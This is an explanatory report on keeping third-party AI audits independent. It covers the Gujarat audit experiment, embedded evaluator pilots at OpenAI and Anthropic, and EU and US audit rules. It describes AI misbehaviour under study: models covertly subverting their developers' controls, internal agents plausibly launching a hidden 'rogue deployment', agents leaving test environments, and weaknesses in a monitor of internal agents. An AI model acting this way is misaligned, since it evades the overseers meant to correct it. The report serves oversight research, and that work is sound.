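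The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But auditors still reported particle readings just under the limit for 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the repeat readings. Some firms worked in both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement can't be due to better auditors.

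The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together. The change in air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

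The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report, and an auditor who wasn't randomly assigned would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

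Gujarat nevertheless adopted only some of them. In 2015 the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state. But 3ie, which supported the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board was still not repeating readings on site four years later. The state was therefore using a combination that nobody had tested. Two other Indian states studied the model and kept their existing rules.

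### What could carry over to AI

Random assignment and central payment could work for AI audits too, because neither depends on what the auditor measures, but they need a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and a visit to a plant took about a day. An audit of an advanced model can take weeks, and Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that the audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. Few audit organisations could take on any company assigned to them at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works.

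Repeating the auditor's work would be harder. Two laboratories that test the same wastewater by the same method should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit on pollution. Some AI audits could be checked in nearly the same way. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the same records, although New York's auditors disagreed even about how to calculate them. But there is no agreed measure of the risk that a model will deceive its developer or help someone build a weapon. Two skilled red teams may honestly find different flaws, and a bonus for agreeing would encourage them to run the same predictable tests.

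As a partial substitute, a regulator could borrow from the auditing games described earlier and occasionally give auditors a model with a planted fault to see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that similarly proposes secretly changing what an inspector is supposed to observe and then checking the report. This would expose lazy or dishonest auditors, but it wouldn't show whether a diligent one had missed a fault that nobody planted.

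Honest reports also need consequences. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's board cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten, whereas New York's law lets an employer keep using a hiring tool whatever its audit finds. A better auditor also doesn't help if the company avoids the audit. About 30% of the plants filed no report in a typical year of the experiment, and the new system did not clearly change that share.

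### Lessons from other industries

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 American audit systems, covering areas from children's products to nursing homes. Ten were third-party systems, and in six of those the audited company chose and paid the auditor. All six required auditors to hold some form of accreditation, but only the systems for financial statements and for greenhouse gas emissions in California required them to rotate. Every system gave the auditor access to confidential information, which outside auditors of AI often struggle to get.

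The findings that Raji and colleagues reviewed are mostly consistent with the Gujarat results. Drivers in the United States tend not to return to an emissions-testing garage that has failed their car, and garages with more opportunity to sell other services pass more cars that should fail. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Enron, an energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies.

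Raji and colleagues want a similar board for AI, which could discipline auditors and decide whether they must rotate. They also see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. They acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that one reform may work only alongside another. For example, an independent auditor can do little without access to the system.

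In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) identified 438 people involved in or close to AI auditing, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and just 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Of the 43 asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four linked to results. Several said that client confidentiality prevented them from sharing, although 82% of those surveyed favoured compulsory disclosure.

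Auditors also had little power to make companies act on their findings. In the survey, 80% had recommended changes that the company didn't make, and 65% said that companies wouldn't commit to fixing the problems an audit found. None of the internal auditors reported lacking access to data or technical details, compared with 58% of contractors and half of the auditors with no contract. These percentages come from very small groups, and most of the respondents were American or European, but they fit the pattern of auditors getting less information when they are more distant from the company.

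### Comparing the remedies

Each proposed remedy deals with some kinds of dependence and leaves others.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Direct payment, and choice of auditor if the fund chooses | The company's control of access, and the fund's need for contributions |
| Assignment by a public body | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Bribes or job offers, if nobody repeats the work |
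| Accreditation | Incompetence | The company's choice of auditor |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Shares, family ties and recent jobs | Hope of future contracts or access |
| Ban on consulting for the same client | Consulting income, and auditing one's own advice | Hope of another audit |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, that was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund. That might be the quickest way to raise the money, but if companies can leave, the fund's managers have a reason not to upset them, so a compulsory levy would be safer. Research funds paid for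 the Gujarat experiment, so its results don't show how well a voluntary pool would work.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting money for assessors and distributing it to them as separate problems. The distinction is useful because even a compulsory levy on companies wouldn't make assessors independent if those companies could influence which assessors received the money.

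Having a public body assign auditors would remove that influence. Raji and colleagues doubt that government agencies have the staff to inspect AI systems themselves, but choosing an auditor takes much less expertise, and in Gujarat software does it. Someone would still have to decide which auditors qualify.

Accreditation could help with that. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' technology, and wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent quality reviews. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the White House's September accord with AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining independence. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if more companies needed that service. The proposals are still reasonable, but Gujarat's auditors had certificates too and filed false readings.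 Accreditation makes auditors more honest only if someone checks their work and is willing to withdraw the accreditation. The American food and drug regulator, for instance, can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the auditor certified a supplier that is later linked to an outbreak of food poisoning.

Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licences, which reduce the supply of auditors and have a mixed record of improving quality in other professions. But respondents to the 2022 survey ranked accrediting auditors among the three least urgent of 13 possible regulations, and compulsory audits as the most urgent.

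Conflict-of-interest rules are the easiest remedy to adopt without a new institution. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' interests, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on selling other services to audited companies. They also note that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it, so a strict ban on shareholders working as auditors would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

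Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that organisations working inside AI companies should have full editorial control, do no other significant business with those companies, and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. The payment condition wouldn't remove the incentive in the example above, where the fee was fixed and only the chance of renewal depended on the findings.

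*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, also has gaps. Its check on employment overlooks recent jobs and pending job offers, and its donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an evaluator is assessing his sister's AI company when it offers him a job at four times his salary. The standard also can't stop a company from using future access to pressure an evaluator.

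An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces connections between the forum's twelve members and the industry. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Many of the members also grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose supporters donate to the causes they think will do the most good, including AI safety. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to this movement. Such ties could lead to bias, but they don't prove that any particular finding was wrong. Disclosing them would at least let readers judge for themselves.

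A ban on consulting for the same client is narrower and easier to check. It would prevent Andersen's conflict and stop a consultancy from auditing its own controls. The evidence from other industries mostly supports a ban, though Raji and colleagues cite one study in which the chance to sell other services didn't affect the quality of expert reports on takeovers. A ban wouldn't be enough by itself, because the auditors in Gujarat had a reason to lie that didn't depend on consulting income.

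### Working inside the company

None of these rules covers friendships between evaluators and company staff. Chiodo warned Krywko that evaluators who get a desk at an AI company and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that outsiders would come to see things as the company does.

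The counterargument is that auditors who keep their distance from a company learn less about it, and Chiodo's own insistence that auditors need access to people supports this. Raji and colleagues describe a trade-off between bias and expertise. An auditor might need a long time just to understand the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform. Food safety inspectors who often visit the same site may learn more about it, but they are also more exposed to social pressure and even bribery.

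In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed. This is only limited evidence against the view of some psychologists and economists that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client, because those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. An evaluator who works beside a company's engineers for months would form much closer ties.

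In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. One captured team would then be easier to notice, although teams that share an office could gradually develop the same bias. A team that had never worked inside the company could also repeat a sample of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

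Rotating auditors is another compromise. American law requires the lead partner on a company's financial audit to change periodically but lets the firm stay, which preserves some of its knowledge of the client. Raji and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether this works. One study found few benefits overall, but companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a new partner took over.

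## What have outsiders working inside AI companies been able to check?

Keeping embedded evaluators independent became a practical problem in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. Apollo Research welcomed these promises in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators got too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on company decisions.

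Evaluators who tested models from outside often had little evidence to work with. When METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it could query the model for ten business days and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the published summary, but Anthropic could edit it before METR gave final approval.

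Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had already examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that spring, along with some private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

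On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to test and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

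### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November OpenAI named its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They were Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internals of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms of the assessments. The table compares these terms, with a dash where one is unclear.

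| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? |
| Duration | Four months, six people | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
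| Access | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Model internals |
| Staff contact | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | — | — | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
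| Payment | — | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | — |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings | One report, on released models only | Findings as the work proceeds |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information | OpenAI may remove confidential information | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information | OpenAI may remove confidential information |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states its general policy of refusing payment, although companies do supply access and computing.

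Goodfire's role is different because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a developer isn't the same as auditing it. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

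Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

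Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models. If it found that OpenAI's tests catch deception in a released model but miss it in the internal one, it could publish only the first finding. The report could be accurate and still omit a problem with the type of model behind most of the Hugging Face activity. The board committee would know about the problem, but it is part of OpenAI. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

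Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had ignored a warning, for example, Apollo would need to find a record of this or get OpenAI to confirm it. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to get elsewhere. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

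### Short of what Altman promised

Critics quickly compared the pilot with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees help outsiders because "they tell you what you're missing."

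Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that embedded auditing can work only if auditors have the same access as employees, rather than "being hired to do a specific job". He thought that Altman had promised too much and that the company now wanted to back out quietly.

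OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

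Both descriptions can be accurate, because deep access to a few things is still narrow. Whether narrow access is enough depends on the question. METR may not need the company's messages to study one training run. But assessors limited to approved records and people are poorly placed to find a problem that nobody anticipated. For example, an assessor who could speak only to OpenAI's leaders might have missed the warning signs that one of its teams noticed before the Hugging Face break-in.

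Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible assessors, and finds it plausible that the pilot meets the company's commitments under the White House accord. But he says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. Transluce's description of its access supports his conclusion.

### Apollo's complaint

Apollo's assessment was the broadest of the four, and within three weeks Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing how much it covered. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had set out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to keep building advanced models safely. Here "subversion" means a model working against the methods its developers use to align or control it, or will use on its successors.

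1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. Someone would notice if a model reasoned about it.

OpenAI's announcement adopted much the same four claims. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had understood the whole assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo could check at most the first claim, and only for that part. Another stage of training might have rewarded subversion, and training records can't show what a model did later, when employees used it for work.

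*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the accusation a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Asked about the dispute, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety.

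Chen's word "initial" matters because OpenAI had announced a two-stage assessment and may have meant to widen Apollo's access in the second stage. But the access Meinke described is narrower than what OpenAI had promised even for the first stage, which included more than one selected model, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Nightingale had criticised the pilot from the start, but if Meinke's description is right, its conclusion follows from the four claims.

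Apollo knew the pilot was limited when it accepted it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. That right has already proved useful, because without it the public might have learned of the narrower scope only from the final reports, or not at all. The talks were still under way on 5 December.

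### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had meanwhile finished a longer assessment at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice and respond to a danger. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November.

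Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out its assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

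*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's access to Anthropic exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR had scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try those models itself and wasn't given the chance. It therefore relied on Anthropic's measurements, much as an auditor does in indirect verification.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data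 gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from other developers in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, a doubling of the pace would include a 20% increase from everything else, so progress without the extra help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

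A summary can easily omit these limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's figure concerns tasks with clear goals, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain.

### Judging a conclusion without its evidence

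Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had been unable to describe, including estimates of progress in Anthropic's algorithms and details of what might slow the company's research.

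Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A competitor could learn a lot from knowing which improvements had worked, and helping competitors move faster would add to the danger METR was studying. But readers can't tell whether every redaction served that purpose, because Anthropic chose what to redact and readers can't see what was removed. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a reader who doubts this can't see which bottlenecks METR considered.

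METR's conclusion is best treated as expert testimony. Because the evidence isn't published, readers can't examine the argument itself and have to estimate how reliable METR is. For example, a reader might think it equally likely that Anthropic's progress has or hasn't sped up by at least half, and that METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. METR's report then raises the odds of a speed-up to four to one. If the reader thinks METR would have reported a speed-up 40% of the time even without one, the odds are only two to one.

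There are reasons to trust METR here. It saw the redacted material, disclosed that its conclusions depended on that material, wrote that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and was willing to contradict Anthropic. But METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently.

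It is harder to say which result Anthropic would have preferred. Evidence of rapid acceleration strengthens the case for regulating the company, but investors may like it, and Amodei himself had warned that AI was increasingly building its successors. So readers can't assume that the company's interests pushed the estimate in either direction.

Readers who draw their own conclusions from what remains could also be misled, because METR formed its view from all the evidence it saw, whereas the public has a selection made by Anthropic. The published range of 1.1 to 2.9 supports the claim that progress sped up, but the narrower claim that it roughly doubled depends more on trusting METR. The best check would be for a second team with no ties to METR to study the unredacted evidence.

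Evidence the assessor never got is a bigger problem than redaction. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached any conclusion. METR therefore can't vouch, even in private, for anything Anthropic says about that division.

### What only insiders could have found

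The most valuable discovery at Anthropic came from comparing its public claims with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

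The public statement was arguably true, so no test of Anthropic's products could have exposed the problem. The difference also mattered in practice, because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

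In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. By the autumn, METR could offer its own estimate as well as criticise the company's reasoning.

Access also let METR learn when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, including models the company never released. Outsiders who count only public launches would underestimate how fast Anthropic was progressing, and would not know which models were already helping to build the next ones.

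At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents and found weaknesses in it, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified the fixes.

None of this work shows that either company's models are safe. METR's acceleration estimate measures how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and METR agreed that risk was low for models from July. At OpenAI, METR's first assessment covers one training run, so a clean result would be little evidence about other models or later training. The assessments also can't show which company is safer, because the assessors asked different questions and had different access.

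People may treat the existence of these assessments as evidence of safety before the assessors report anything. Transluce's six weeks run into January, and Apollo was still negotiating its access in early December. Yet Faisal reports that OpenAI already uses such arrangements to argue against government-led oversight, saying that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate advanced models and that the industry can stay safe by inviting outsiders in. OpenAI did not ask any of its four assessors to examine whether voluntary access can replace government oversight.

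## What do current laws and standards require an audit to cover?

No US or EU law yet requires developers of advanced models to have an independent audit, although Illinois will from 2028. The EU already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, but it will let the makers of most high-risk AI systems assess their own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic give outsiders access voluntarily. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but the agreement doesn't define independence.

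| | Digital Services Act: yearly audit | EU AI Act: self-assessment | EU AI Act: Commission evaluation | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | High-risk systems, such as hiring tools | General-purpose models | Six companies' controls on their most advanced models |
| Criteria | The Act's duties, plus commitments under codes of conduct | The Act's rules on data, accuracy, human oversight and other matters | The Act's duties for developers, and risks to the EU as a whole | Whether the controls work |
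| Auditor | An outside firm that the platform hires | Usually the company itself | The Commission, or experts it appoints | An "independent" auditor or evaluator that the company hires |
| Access | Relevant data, premises and staff | The company's own records | The model, including source code if necessary | No terms reported |
| Publication | The report, minus confidential parts | A declaration and a database entry | None required | Reports go to a committee of the board |
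| Consequence | A response within a month; fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act | No sale in the EU without it; fines of up to 3% or €15 million | Restriction or withdrawal of the model; fines of up to 3% or €15 million | None that anyone can enforce |

### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act makes each large platform pay for an audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, such as explaining how it recommends content, handling complaints and reducing the risks its service creates. The audit covers AI mainly in the systems that rank and remove posts.

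The Act has stricter rules on independence than most AI audits follow. An audit firm can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays the firm, which gives the firm the same incentive to be lenient that distorted the old audits in Gujarat.

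The auditor must reach each conclusion with "reasonable" assurance, the higher of the two levels that financial auditors commonly use. The conclusion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose an auditor examines 60 duties and a platform has a 95% chance of avoiding a negative conclusion on each. If the results are independent, the chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion is 0.95^60, or about 5%. A platform with one minor breach gets the same overall opinion as one that ignores most of the law, so readers have to look at the conclusions on each duty.

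Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. In some of them, the auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. An auditor may have good reasons not to pre-empt an official finding, but this leaves readers with the least information where compliance is most in doubt. Platforms also partly shaped the audit criteria. Many duties use broad words such as "diligent" or "timely", and under the Commission's detailed rules the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor starts from those benchmarks but may choose others.

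If an audit isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The audit itself carries no penalty. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, based on an investigation it had opened before the first audits.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a company sells a high-risk system. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. For most of these uses, the company does the assessment itself, so the assessment is a first-party audit in ISO's terms. The company checks its quality procedures and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in a public EU database. An employer who looks up a hiring tool there will find the declaration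 but not the test results.

Outside bodies must assess AI systems in two cases. A company that makes biometric identification software needs an outside assessment unless it has fully followed official European standards. AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, is assessed as part of that certification.

The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which partly addresses the problem of systems that change after an audit. But if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. In the invented benefits case, the vendor might have avoided a new assessment of release 4 by describing the retraining in advance.

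These duties were to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready.

General-purpose models come under different rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer complies with the Act, or if the model may pose a risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model. This is the only one of the four regimes in which the company neither does the assessment nor chooses who does it. But no model has to pass an evaluation before release. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which may limit what the Commission can do about internal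 models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### State laws and Congress

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also describe how they use outside evaluators and how far those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but a developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

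A published framework could still help an auditor by providing a criterion that the company can't quietly change later. But the criterion is weak if the company wrote it to be easy to meet, which was Goodman and Trehu's complaint about Google's privacy assessments.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers of advanced AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

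Congress has passed nothing comparable. The first title of *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) covers the governance of advanced AI, but in June it was a discussion draft without a bill number. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that at the end of September Congress was at an impasse and President Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI. Anthropic has also circulated its own bill. The Next Web reported in October that the bill would let evaluators work without a licence, and that Anthropic planned to rewrite another part of it after safety advocates objected.

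### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord describes four layers of control, set out by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

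1. Controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

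This structure is sensible, and it also covers models in training. Banks and other large companies organise their controls in much the same way. But the third layer depends on terms the accord doesn't define. Desai points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

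The auditor's task is also unclear, because descriptions of it differ. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, the auditor checks the company's controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. In December the White House spoke of an external auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor might find that an alarm reliably goes off whenever an agent leaves its test environment, without examining why the agent tries to leave. If the company then announced that an independent auditor was monitoring the safety of its models, it would be presenting a check of its controls as safety monitoring.

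The deadlines for the September accord, which set none itself, came from a 3 December meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review its compliance.

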